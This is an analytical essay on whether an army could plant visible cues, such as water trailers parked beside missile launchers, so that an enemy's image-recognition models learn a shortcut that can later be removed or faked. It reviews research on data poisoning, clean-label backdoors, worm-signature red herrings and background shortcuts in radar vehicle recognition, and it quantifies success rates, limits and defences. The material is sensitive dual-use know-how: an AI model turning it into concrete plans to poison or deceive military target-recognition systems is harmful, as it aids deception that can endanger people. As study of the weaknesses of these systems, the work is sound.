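Other researchers have used visible features. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, attacked object detectors by pasting a small pattern into training images without changing the annotations. A typical detector divides an image into cells and scores each one for whether it contains an object. Training pushes that score towards zero wherever the annotators have drawn no box. If the same pattern often appears in the background, the detector learns to treat it as a sign of background and misses objects that carry it. Conversely, pasting a pattern onto every example of a class teaches the detector to report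 that class wherever the pattern appears.

The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time with 5% of the training images poisoned, and the attackers needed no knowledge of the model or how it would be trained. It seems the most feasible of these methods for a staging side to copy, since annotators would not draw a box around a real panel lying on bare ground either. But a real panel would look less consistent across images than a pasted pattern, because its appearance changes with shadow, angle and dirt.

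Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) worked with real objects in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They took 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without accessories such as sunglasses, hats and fake beards, and trained networks to recognise the faces. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make a network mistake one volunteer for another when the first wore sunglasses.

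Their strongest attack used the same gradient matching as Witches' Brew to make faint changes to ordinary photographs of the second volunteer, so that they carried traces of the first volunteer wearing the sunglasses. It used no pictures of the second volunteer in sunglasses. With 10% of his photographs altered, and the larger of two limits on the size of the change, the attack worked 98% to 100% of the time on the main network. The attacker needed access to the training set and had to know the network's architecture.

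For comparison, Dao and colleagues also ran what they called the naive attack, which is much more relevant to staging. They added unedited photographs of the second volunteer wearing the sunglasses, labeled with his own name. On the main network, this never worked for four of the five pairs of volunteers. For the fifth pair, it worked 35% of the time when these photographs made up 5% of the second volunteer's images, and 82% of the time when they made up 10%.

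The exception probably arose because the man being impersonated already wore black-rimmed eyeglasses in most of his ordinary photographs. Even with no sunglasses pictures added, the other volunteer passed for him 26% of the time when wearing sunglasses. The sunglasses also hid the eyes, which the network would otherwise have used to recognise the wearer. When the researchers removed the 34 training pictures with the most sunglasses-like features, the success rate in that test dropped from 62% to 6%.

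Other networks gave mixed results. At 10%, the naive attack on VGG16 scored 99%, 64% and 42% for three pairs of volunteers and 4% or less for three others. On a third network, only one of the six pairs scored above 6%. A staging side could not know in advance which network the enemy would train or which pair of its own vehicles the attack would work on.

These failures do not settle the launcher case. The researchers put the sunglasses in at most a tenth of one person's pictures, whereas the water trailer is in nine-tenths of the launcher pictures. The eyeglasses, which appeared in most of one man's photographs, are a closer comparison, and the network did learn that association, although nobody had planned it. Dao and colleagues also tested the effect of the cue appearing on the wrong person, whereas the staging side needs to know the effect of its absence from the right vehicle. A network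 could easily learn to use the trailer as a cue and still recognise a launcher that stands alone.

They also found that objects merely resembling the chosen accessory could set off the backdoor. For the fake beard, this happened about half the time. A model that links launchers with water trailers might likewise report launchers in farmyards, which could expose the scheme.

### What survives the camera

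The attacks differ in what the attacker has to control.

| Work | What the attackers changed | What they had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Pixels in one image, or in about 50 | The network and its weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pixels in 1% of images | The victim's kind of data |
| Huang and colleagues | Pixels and colours in a small part of the set | The training set |
| Chen and colleagues | Pixels in 0.5% to 1% of images | The training set and some views of the target |
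| Cheng and colleagues | A visible pattern in 5% of images | Nothing about the training |
| Dao and colleagues, strongest attack | Pixels in 5% to 10% of one class | The training set and the type of network |
| Dao and colleagues, naive attack | Real sunglasses on real people | Nothing about the network |

Most of these attackers set exact values in a stored file. Huang and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, and also shifted the colours slightly. A colour image 224 pixels square holds 150,528 values, and the attack depends on the pattern they form. Someone arranging a garrison yard cannot set any of these values, and the hour and the haze alone can change a vehicle's brightness by far more than 3%. The sensor then averages the light within each pixel, and in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels a 12-metre launcher is only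 40 pixels long. Software then resizes and compresses the image.

The best direct evidence on fine patterns comes from Chen and colleagues, who put their poisoned training images through three common kinds of processing. JPEG compression cut the attack's success from 90% to 0.07%, and reducing the number of brightness levels cut it to 2.5%. Success also fell from 90% to 34% when the attacker prepared the poisons for a victim who randomly shifts and flips the training images, but the victim did neither.

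Blurring the images, however, left the attack's success rate at 90%, so losing some fine detail does not always remove a poison. The JPEG result may also exaggerate the protection, because the compression was harsh enough to lower the model's ordinary accuracy from 92% to 84%, and larger pictures would probably be degraded less. The attackers also had not designed their poisons to withstand compression. Zeng and colleagues had earlier claimed that a clean-label attack with an optimised pattern works in physical settings, but Dao and colleagues found the experiments too thinly described to judge.

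None of this gives a staging side a way to produce the faint pattern. Even a poison that survives blurring began as exact pixel values in a file. The staging side therefore seems unable to use the invisible attacks unless it also gets into the dataset, which would be tampering rather than staging.

Large objects that appear repeatedly are different, because a trailer 20 pixels long is still visible after compression, and if shadow hides it in one picture, hundreds of others will show it. The sunglasses pictures were taken with real cameras indoors and outdoors, in different weather and from varying angles and distances, and for some pairs the networks learned from them. The naive attack leaves in doubt whether a network that can detect the cue will come to depend on it.

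In their supplement, Shafahi and colleagues suggested hiding the target in plain sight by adding the airplane to the sky behind a frog, or adding Bob to group photographs in which Alice appears. An army could do this physically by parking a launcher in the background of scenes that the enemy will label "truck". This relies on each picture having only one label. An annotator preparing data for a detector would draw a second box around the launcher, giving the enemy another correctly labeled example of it.

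### Patches on military vehicles

By 2025 researchers had moved from images of frogs and faces to images of military vehicles. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues assembled the MilCivVeh dataset at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. It has 1,456 publicly available images containing 2,438 objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on this dataset.

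They pasted a colourful square into the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". The detector should then label other vehicles as military trucks whenever the square appears. The squares were 10 to 50 pixels wide, in images of 320 by 320 pixels. The success rates below are the lowest and highest across all square sizes and both detectors. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms on unaltered images, and 100 is perfect.

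| Share of images poisoned | Attack success | F1 on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94–95 |
| 20% (YOLOv10 only) | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39% | 77–86 |
| 40% | 35–52% | 62–77 |

These are poor results for an attacker. Even with 40% of the images altered, about half the attempts failed, and the detector did its ordinary work so badly that its owner would probably investigate. The size of the square had no consistent effect. The poisoned detectors also often classified vehicles as trucks when no square was present, in many cases at least as often as when it was. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the wrong labels, not the square, seemed to cause most of the damage.

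This experiment assumed an adversary who could secretly edit the stored training images and rewrite their labels, so it tested neither clean-label poisoning nor staging. The researchers suggested that an adversary might attach physical patches to vehicles or buildings it expects the other side to record, but they did not test this and said it was unclear whether physical patches would behave the same way. Most of the images were also taken from the ground, whereas drones and satellites record from above. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether staging works, and its weak results should not reassure anyone about staged scenes. The results do show that success on ordinary photographs may not carry over, since the original version of this attack, at a 30% share, had reached 49% and 76% on two civilian datasets.

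Liezenga and colleagues argued that thorough testing would reveal poisoning that makes a detector fail on a whole class without a patch or other trigger. For the launcher and its trailer, whether testing reveals the poisoning depends on the test images. If the collecting side tests on a random fifth of its 500 launcher pictures, only about ten of those 100 will show a launcher without a trailer. A detector that missed all ten and found the rest would still score 90%.

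## Planted background cues and shortcut learning in target recognition

Whether a detector would miss those ten launchers depends on how heavily it relies on the trailer. Training does not favor the missile tubes over the trailer. The trailer may be easier to learn because it looks much the same in every picture, while the launcher may be raised, lowered or half under a net.

Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) summarizes the general pattern, which Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020, that networks use the easiest available cue, which is often not the intended one.

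Most shortcuts arise by accident. Launchers may stand on gravel in every picture because depots have gravel, and a model that has learned to rely on the gravel will fail whenever the scenery changes. The collecting side may well discover this during an exercise. When the staging side plants the cue, however, it knows what the cue is, can keep it in place through years of collection and testing, and can choose when to remove it.

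Planted cues also compete with accidental ones. All 500 launcher pictures in the example come from five garrisons. If the network can already recognise a launcher by the look of those five yards, the trailer adds little, and the network will do badly once the launchers disperse into the woods, even without the trailer.

### The launcher as a Bayes calculation

Bayes' rule quantifies how strongly the trailer suggests a launcher. It multiplies the odds of a launcher before anyone looks at the picture by a likelihood ratio for each thing in the picture. The ratio is how often that thing occurs with a launcher divided by how often it occurs without one.

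Of the 50,000 pictures, 500 contain a launcher, so the starting odds are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. A trailer appears in 450 of the 500 launcher pictures (90%) and in 495 of the 49,500 others (1%), so its likelihood ratio is 90. When a trailer is present, the odds of a launcher become 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. Counting gives the same answer, since 450 of the 945 pictures with a trailer contain a launcher.

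A missing trailer cuts the odds of a launcher roughly tenfold, because trailers are missing from 10% of the launcher pictures and 99% of the others, a ratio of about 0.101.

Now suppose that the vehicle's own appearance favours "launcher" by 200 to 1. Then

odds with the trailer = 1/99 × 200 × 90 ≈ 182, a probability of about 99.5%

odds without the trailer = 1/99 × 200 × 0.101 ≈ 0.204, a probability of about 17%

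A model that ignored trailers would give the launcher 67% in both cases. The outcome depends a good deal on the strength of the other evidence.

| Vehicle's appearance favours "launcher" by | Trailer present | Trailer ignored | Trailer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 82% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 to 1 | 99.5% | 67% | 17% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

Leaving the trailer behind matters when haze, distance or a camouflage net makes the vehicle hard to identify, but it barely matters in a sharp picture that clearly shows the missile tubes.

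Multiplying the ratios like this is called naive Bayes. It assumes independence, meaning that within both the launcher pictures and the other pictures, the vehicle looks the same whether or not a trailer stands next to it. That could easily be false. Suppose the ratio of 200 comes from 400 of the 500 launcher pictures and 198 lookalikes among the other 49,500. Under independence, only about two of the lookalikes have a trailer. But if the lookalikes are mostly heavy trucks at the same garrisons, whose crews also need water, perhaps 99 of them do. The probability of a launcher is then 360/459, or 78%, with the trailer and 40/139, or 29%, without it, so the trailer still misleads, but much less than under independence.

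Unlike a naive Bayes calculator, a neural network can learn this kind of dependence. But where independence does hold, even a perfect learner would give 17% for this collection. The average of −ln p is lowest when p matches the real fraction in the training data, and 40 of the 236 pictures that look like a launcher and have no trailer really are launchers. The 17% becomes wrong in war, when no launcher has a trailer.

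The collecting side's habit of repeating rare images changes the probabilities again. If its engineers repeat the launcher images until they make up half of the training set, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the model gives the launcher without a trailer a 95% probability of being a launcher. The repetition also makes false alarms much easier to cause. A lorry whose appearance counts against "launcher" by 10 to 1 would now get a 90% probability of being a launcher if a trailer stood beside it.

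### Leaving the trailer behind or parking it elsewhere

Once war begins, the staging side can make the enemy's model miss launchers by leaving the trailers behind, or detect launchers that aren't there by parking the trailers beside ordinary lorries. In the table above, the launcher score for a lorry that faintly resembles a launcher rises from 0.5% to 82% when the trailer is added.

Hiding launchers takes almost no effort on the day, but every crew has to comply, because a launcher that brings its trailer along is easier to find than before. Creating false launchers takes trailers, lorries and people to move them, much like any other decoy. It is also easier to detect, because an analyst who checks a dozen reported launchers and finds a lorry and a water trailer each time will work out what is happening. When a real launcher is missed, there is no report to check.

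Most experiments move the cue rather than remove it. Like the sunglasses tests, they therefore can't show whether a model would miss a launcher that appears without the cue.

### Red herrings for worm detectors

The idea of planting a feature to withdraw it later comes from computer security. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) studied systems that learn to block worms, malicious programs that copy themselves between computers. Such a system collects network messages already known to be attacks or harmless, and looks for strings of bytes that distinguish the attacks. Those strings form a signature, and a filter blocks messages that match it. A worm's author can scramble most of the message but must keep the bytes that break into the target machine, which correspond to the launcher's missile tubes.

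In what the paper calls a red herring attack, the worm's author adds strings that do nothing. Every sample is still a real attack with the correct label. One learner in a system called Polygraph built its signature from all the strings its attack samples shared, and blocked a message only if it contained every one. If each copy of the worm carries 400 useless strings, all 400 enter the signature. The worm's author then leaves one out, and the filter misses every new copy until the learner has collected a fresh sample and removed that string. He can repeat this until he runs out of useless strings.

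A simpler version needs no such timing. Each copy carries each useless string with probability p. After the learner has seen s samples, about 400pˢ of the 400 useless strings have appeared in every sample, and a new copy carries all of those with probability p^(400pˢ). With p = 0.995 and s = 100, the signature contains about 242 useless strings and the filter misses 70% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues tested this on Polygraph with a real exploit, and the measured rates matched the formula. They also modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. Before the learner had a correct signature, a scrambled worm without useless strings infected 4,990 machines, while one that dropped its useless strings one at a time infected 330,000.

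Polygraph also had a naive Bayes learner, which withstood both versions. It multiplied likelihood ratios as in the launcher example, but only for strings that were present, so a missing string never counted against a message. Its threshold depended on the scores of harmless messages, which the red herrings didn't change. A launcher model with the same design would give the lone launcher 67% instead of 17%. Ordinary network training doesn't impose this restriction, so an image model can learn to treat a missing trailer as evidence against a launcher.

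Newsome and colleagues found a way to defeat the Bayes learner. The worm's author borrows strings that occur together in one kind of harmless message and puts only a few of them into each copy of the worm. Harmless messages that contain the full set then look more suspicious than the worm, so the filter must either block them or let the worm through. A staging side might do something similar with equipment common at fire stations, so the enemy could find launchers only by accepting a false alarm at every fire station.

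These results don't transfer directly to images. A worm's author writes every byte of every sample, while the staging side doesn't know which pictures the enemy will keep. Polygraph's strictest learner also required every feature in its signature to be present for a match, which an image network does not. Hamsa, a rival system that stopped adding strings once its signature was specific enough, missed 5% of copies where Polygraph missed 70%. Still, the weakness isn't limited to Polygraph. *Limits of Learning-based Signature* gives lower bounds on how quickly any learner of this type can find a good signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

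### Billboards beside traffic lights

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, ran what seems to be the closest experiment to staging so far. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a network that classifies the nearest traffic light as green, red or yellow from a car's camera view. The network first learned in a simulated town with 24 lights, where it scored 99.57%. In a second town, with 37 lights, it scored only 65.51%, which gave its owners a reason to retrain it there.

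The attacker expects this and puts electronic billboards beside some of the second town's lights. During the retraining period, each billboard shows a dog when its light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The attacker does not alter the lights or the recorded images, and every label is correct. Once the retrained network is in use, the billboards show the cat at green, the fish at red and the dog at yellow, so each animal indicates the wrong colour.

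Billboards did no harm by themselves. A network retrained on unpoisoned pictures of the second town scored 98.25% on a test that included them. Retraining with the matched animals produced these scores after the switch:

| Lights staged in training, out of 37 | Billboards at the same lights | Billboards at different lights | Billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
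| 5 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 33.89% | – | 35% |

The results at different lights matter most for staging because they show that the network had not just memorised particular junctions. They appear to be averages over the whole town, including the staged lights, so the network probably scored a little higher at completely unfamiliar lights. Even so, staging three of the town's 37 lights lowered the network's score across the town by about 13 points.

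Increasing the number of staged lights from nine to 18 lowered the score at those lights by only another two points, but staging all 37 nearly halved it. This is probably because the network still had to learn the colours of the lamps as long as some lights had no billboard.

Even with every light staged, the network did not rely on the billboards alone. Every billboard was wrong, so relying only on them would have given an accuracy of zero. The network's actual accuracy, 33.89%, is about what random guessing would achieve among three equally common colours. That figure alone can't show whether the network was following the animals or whether they merely disrupted its predictions.

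Patel and colleagues also varied how much of the network they retrained, using 18 staged lights. Accuracy at those lights was 73.66% when they retrained the last layers, which held 21% of the weights, 65.66% when they retrained 42% of the weights, and 62.41% when they retrained everything. The attack therefore grew stronger as they retrained more of the network, whereas retraining the whole network had made the attack harder with Shafahi and colleagues' invisible changes. A billboard is visible in the picture, and a network can learn it more thoroughly when more of its weights are retrained. Other pictures on the billboards worked about as well as the animals.

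The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. The animal always matched the lamp at a staged light, whereas the trailer is missing from one launcher picture in ten. The billboard could be far larger in the frame than the lamp, at distances of up to 35 metres. The simulator recorded 60 frames a second, so the 12,400 pictures of each colour contained many near-duplicates of a few dozen junctions.

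The experiment also tested only one of the staging side's two options. The billboards changed their pictures, so it supports the idea of moving a cue to create false detections. But they never went blank or disappeared, so it provides no evidence on whether the network would have misread a light with no billboard, which corresponds to the launcher without its trailer.

No one appears to have published an independent replication or repeated the experiment on a real street. In the closest later work, *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) argue that a realistic adversary can manipulate scenes but not annotations. They attacked detectors for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and records a scene as a cloud of points. They added a cluster of 250 points to a few cars in the training set without changing the labels. Afterwards, the detector tended to report a pedestrian or cyclist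 as a car when the same cluster appeared on them. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, this worked 73% of the time on one widely used detector. But Parsons and Li inserted the points by computer, after optimising their positions on a substitute network. They say it is physically plausible that a real object could have the same effect, but leave testing this to future work.

Another result suggests that it matters where crews park the trailer. Besides testing sunglasses, Dao and colleagues tried to make an animal classifier mistake a cat for another animal when a tennis ball was in the picture. Their strongest pixel-editing attack worked at most 36% of the time with the ball, though at its best settings it almost never failed with sunglasses. They think the ball worked less well because, unlike the sunglasses, it leaves the important features in view. A trailer parked beside a launcher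 also hides nothing, so it would be less like the sunglasses than one parked in front of the missile tubes.

### Vehicles identified from the ground around them

Radar images provide evidence from real sensors and real military vehicles, although nobody planted cues in them. MSTAR is a public collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles, released in the late 1990s by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Modern networks score about 99% on it.

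Shaya tested how much of that score depended on the vehicle by setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image to zero. This left a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

ATRNet-STAR is a newer and much larger collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Its makers criticised MSTAR for using a single grass field and for the false correlation between vehicle and background, but their own collection also has this correlation. With the vehicle masked out, a network scored 63.3%, where guessing would give 2.5%. Shaya also checked whether the position of the masked square revealed the vehicle type, and a network given only the position scored 5.2%.

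These figures show that the ground carries information about the label. A network given the whole image might not use that information, because the vehicle alone is enough. Networks scored 98.5% on MSTAR and 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR with everything outside a central square removed.

Changing the scene is a better test of how much a network relies on the background. Shaya trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from factories, streets and woodland. Networks given whole images scored 96.8% on unseen pictures of the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. Networks trained and tested on only an 80-pixel-wide square around the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes. The background therefore lowered accuracy there, but only by about 8 points. Most of the fall remained after Shaya removed the background, so the look of the vehicles must also have changed.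 Some ground was also left in the square, since a typical vehicle was only about 45 pixels wide.

Training a network on radar images from the start may not make it pay more attention to the vehicle. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network trained on a broad collection so that others can adapt it. It learned from about 180,000 SAR images, but it relied on the background more than the network that had started from ordinary photographs. With the vehicle masked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, about 6 and 4 points higher than the other network. On whole images the two scored almost the same, so a standard test would not have revealed the difference. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on vehicles alone. Shaya suggests that it learned ground texture especially well because its training consisted of filling in hidden parts of radar images,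 but did not test this, and the results cover only one model with one training recipe.

According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues warned about the MSTAR problem in 2004 and 2005. Belloni and colleagues later tested a classifier trained on whole images. Erasing the ground from the test images cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, and erasing the vehicle instead cut it only slightly more, to 27%. Part of that loss may have occurred because the classifier never saw images with erased areas in training. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the ground in the test images with other ground, which is the closest radar test to moving a trailer, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

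Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (automatic target recognition), measured how much a network relies on the ground when the vehicle is also visible. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, radar shadow and ground, and recorded the network's score for the correct label with each combination of regions visible. From these scores they calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the amount the region adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the regions could be revealed.

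There are six such orders. Suppose that the ground adds 3 points when it comes first, which happens in two of them. It adds 5 when only the vehicle is already there, 4 when only the shadow is, and 5 when it comes last, which also happens in two orders. Its Shapley value is (3 + 3 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 5)/6, or about 4.2. If the whole image scores 12, the ground accounts for 35% of the score.

In eight real networks, the ground contributed between 27% and 50% of the score. ConvNeXtTiny had both the highest ground share and the highest test accuracy, 98.19%, and only 27% of its score came from the vehicle. The pattern across the eight networks is stronger evidence than the exact shares, which depend on what the researchers put in place of a missing region and on an outline of each vehicle that doesn't always fit the image.

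Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness varied by vehicle type, and followed the same pattern in the training and test images. When they evened out this ratio, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture. All the scenes were flat grassland. Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of vegetation change its radar echo, and the public record of the collection doesn't explain why these would have varied with vehicle type.

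Nobody arranged the MSTAR shortcut, and a person looking at the images would probably not have noticed it. A network could therefore quite plausibly learn a cue as obvious as a trailer. Engineers can use the same masking test on their own models. The MSTAR result is weaker evidence that a planted object would have as much effect, because ground fills most of every MSTAR image and surrounds every vehicle, while a trailer takes up a small patch to one side.

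### The tank classifier that learned the weather

The best-known example of a shortcut in target recognition probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on pictures the researchers had held back from training, then failed on a new set. The photographer had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

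*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects many versions of the tank story, which disagree on nearly every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. In some versions, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's version, the photos differed because two rolls of film had been developed differently, while another author attributed the difference to morning and afternoon shadows. No version has been traced to a report of the experiment.

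The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much to spread the tank story. A 1992 article he wrote with Stuart Dreyfus, quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is an older name for neural network research). Hubert's book of the same year retold it without the word "legend".

The tank story may have started as a question raised by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which someone described a network that could detect tanks in pictures. He remembered saying that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he didn't mention anyone checking this.

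Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did real research of this kind in 1962 and 1963, working on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The investigation suggests, as a guess, that this was the work Fredkin heard about. If so, the network could hardly have learned to detect the weather, because the group's early studies already used a filter that removes overall brightness from the picture.

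A similar story, about a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, does have a source. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained that classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its decisions. It is a small laboratory case of a planted cue, though people often retell it as an accident.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that biased collections are a real problem but a smaller one than the story implies. It cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car recogniser fell only from 57% to 36% when tested on pictures from another collection. The fall from 96.8% to 22.8% on ATRNet-STAR is much larger, so the size of the problem seems to vary a lot with the data.

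The investigation also explains why a modern network would be unlikely to learn the weather in particular. Engineers routinely even out the brightness of training images and randomly change their colours, and they usually start from a network that already responds to edges and shapes. These practices do little to stop a network from learning the trailer, which has edges and a shape and remains visible after the brightness changes.

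## How much of the data the adversary must control

A network will learn the trailer only if it appears often enough in the training data. That frequency can be counted in four ways, which give very different impressions of the same operation.

| Measure | In the launcher example |
|---|---|
| Share of the whole dataset | 450 of 50,000 images, or 0.9% |
| Share of one class | 450 of 500 launcher images, or 90% |
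| Number of examples | 450 |
| Number of independent scenes | 5 garrisons |

Researchers often report only the poisoned share of the whole dataset, which gives little information about the other measures, such as the number of poisoned images. The 1% that Zhu and colleagues reported could mean five images in a set of 500 or 500 images in a set of 50,000. The share also depends on how the collecting side trains its network. If its engineers repeat the existing launcher pictures until they fill half of the training set, the staged pictures make up 45% of the images used in training.

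Independent scenes are the hardest to count. Ninety pictures of one yard show the same buildings and tarmac, and probably the same parking habits, so each adds less to the training data than a picture of a new place would.

### Owning the class

In most work on data poisoning, the attacker is an outsider who slips a few files into a huge collection. If he posts 450 pictures of launchers with trailers to a public archive that already holds 100,000 launcher pictures, he controls about 0.45% of the class, and he can't stop other photographers from adding launchers without trailers. But if an army owns nearly all the launchers of one type, almost every picture of that launcher shows a scene that the army arranged or could have arranged.

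This advantage applies only to rare equipment that stays in its own country. If the army has sold the launcher abroad, the collecting side can photograph the buyers' launchers. If the target were an ordinary truck with 20,000 pictures in the dataset, 450 staged pictures would be about 2% of the class.

The share of the class that the adversary controls matters much more for hiding launchers than for creating false ones. The table below repeats the earlier Bayes calculation with fewer staged pictures, for a lookalike and a real launcher. If the model ignores trailers, the probability of being a launcher is 5% for the lookalike and 67% for the real one.

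| Launcher pictures with a trailer | Lookalike beside a trailer | Real launcher without one |
|---|---|---|
| 450 of 500 | 82% | 17% |
| 250 of 500 | 72% | 51% |
| 50 of 500 | 34% | 65% |
| 5 of 500 | 5% | 67% |

A missing trailer is evidence against a launcher only if nearly all launchers in the training data have one. If only 50 of 500 pictures are staged, leaving the trailer behind does almost nothing to hide a launcher.

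Producing false launchers takes far fewer pictures if the cue is unusual. Suppose the crews use an object that appears in only five of the other 49,500 pictures. Five launcher pictures with that object are enough to raise the figure for the lookalike to 83%, about the same as with 450 pictures of launchers with an ordinary trailer. The figure for the launcher without the object stays at 67%.

These results are for an ideal calculator that uses every regularity in the data, however rare. A real network might well ignore five pictures out of 50,000.

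### Three marked images among 50,000

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing), which have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. They picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to between one and 5,000 of its training images, without changing any labels. Some patterns were small marks, such as a square in the corner, and others were random speckle across the whole image.

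They measured the result with a spurious score. This is the fraction of test images x for which

f(x with the pattern) − f(x) > ε

where f is the probability that the network gives to the target class. They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes. Suppose a network gives a picture of a seven a 1% probability of being a zero, and 15% once the pattern is on it. That picture counts towards the score, even though the network may still answer "seven". If 300 of 1,000 test images behave this way, the score is 30%.

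With the strongest speckle, the score rose significantly as the number of marked examples went from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. In some cases, one marked image in 60,000 was enough to produce a significant rise. Ordinary test accuracy barely changed, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10 across all of these models.

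It took more examples to produce wrong answers. Yang and colleagues also put the pattern on test images from the other classes and measured how accurately the network still classified them. Strong speckle lowered this accuracy somewhat even in networks that had never seen the pattern, presumably because speckle makes any image harder to read. Accuracy began to fall noticeably further at around 10 to 100 marked examples, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set.

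Patterns that changed the image more scored higher, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 on the three collections. When the researchers compared architectures, only the simplest networks learned a small corner mark from fewer than 100 examples. ResNets and VGG16, which are closer to the networks in modern detectors, did not. A water trailer resembles the corner mark more than it resembles speckle over the whole frame, so the figure of one to three examples is a poor guide to how many an adversary would need to stage.

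Their experiment with natural photographs is more relevant. NICO++ contains about 56,000 photographs, each labeled with an object, such as airplane, and a context, such as autumn, grass or water. In each trial the researchers removed every training picture with a chosen context, then put back a few that all showed the same object. They fine-tuned a ResNet50, much as a military force might do with reconnaissance images. They then tested the model on pictures of other objects in that context and counted how often it mislabeled them as the planted object.

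Ten examples, less than 0.02% of the training images by the paper's count, had a significant effect in five of nine trials. With 100 examples, the effect was significant in every trial that used dim light or grass as the context.

"Significant" here means the change was too large to put down to chance, though it could still be fairly small. The researchers had also removed the context from the rest of the training set, so the network never saw a different object in it. The launcher dataset, by contrast, has 495 pictures of trailers without launchers. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a rare object could cause false launcher detections, but it didn't test whether an airplane outside its autumn setting became harder to recognise.

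Rare examples can also reveal that a model was trained on them. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a face recogniser trained on a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background later rated other people with pink backgrounds as more likely to be Blair. Anyone who could query the model could infer that the picture was in the training set. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, a program that guessed whether an image had been in the training set generally did better on marked images when there were few of them. The side staging scenes could in principle use this to find out whether the enemy had trained on pictures of them, but it would need access to the enemy's model.

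### A linear model of a rare cue

To explain why so few examples matter, Yang and colleagues analysed a much simpler learner, linear regression with two equally common classes. It learns to output +1 for the target class and −1 for the other. Each class differs from the other in a real feature, and a fraction γ of the target class also carries the cue. From their equations, when γ is small, adding the cue to an input raises the output by about

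A/(A + I) × r/(1 + r), where r = γP/(2S)

P is the cue's squared strength, and S is its variance across examples. I and A are the same quantities for the real feature. The first factor doesn't depend on how many examples carry the cue. The second rises steeply at first as that number grows, then levels off.

Suppose I = 1, A = 1, P = 50 and S = 0.1, which describes a strong cue that looks nearly the same every time. If 0.4% of the class carries the cue, then r = 1 and the cue raises the output by 0.25. If 5% of the class carries it, more than twelve times as many examples, the rise is only 0.48. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition, because most of the change happens just above zero. If the cue varies fifty times as much (S = 5), the rise at 0.4% is only 0.01. A trailer seen in different shadows and from different angles is this more variable kind of cue.

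Two remedies also follow from the model. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, which discourages the learner from relying heavily on a feature that few examples support. In the formula, it adds the same amount to A and S. A penalty of 0.9 cuts the rise at 0.4% from 0.25 to 0.06. Adding random noise to the inputs also increases A and S, and makes the cue less reliable.

Yang and colleagues don't claim that this analysis applies to neural networks, but both remedies helped in their network experiments. At a suitable strength, each lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on marked test images, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the effect completely. Gradient clipping, which limits how far one batch of examples can move the weights, did not help without lowering ordinary accuracy.

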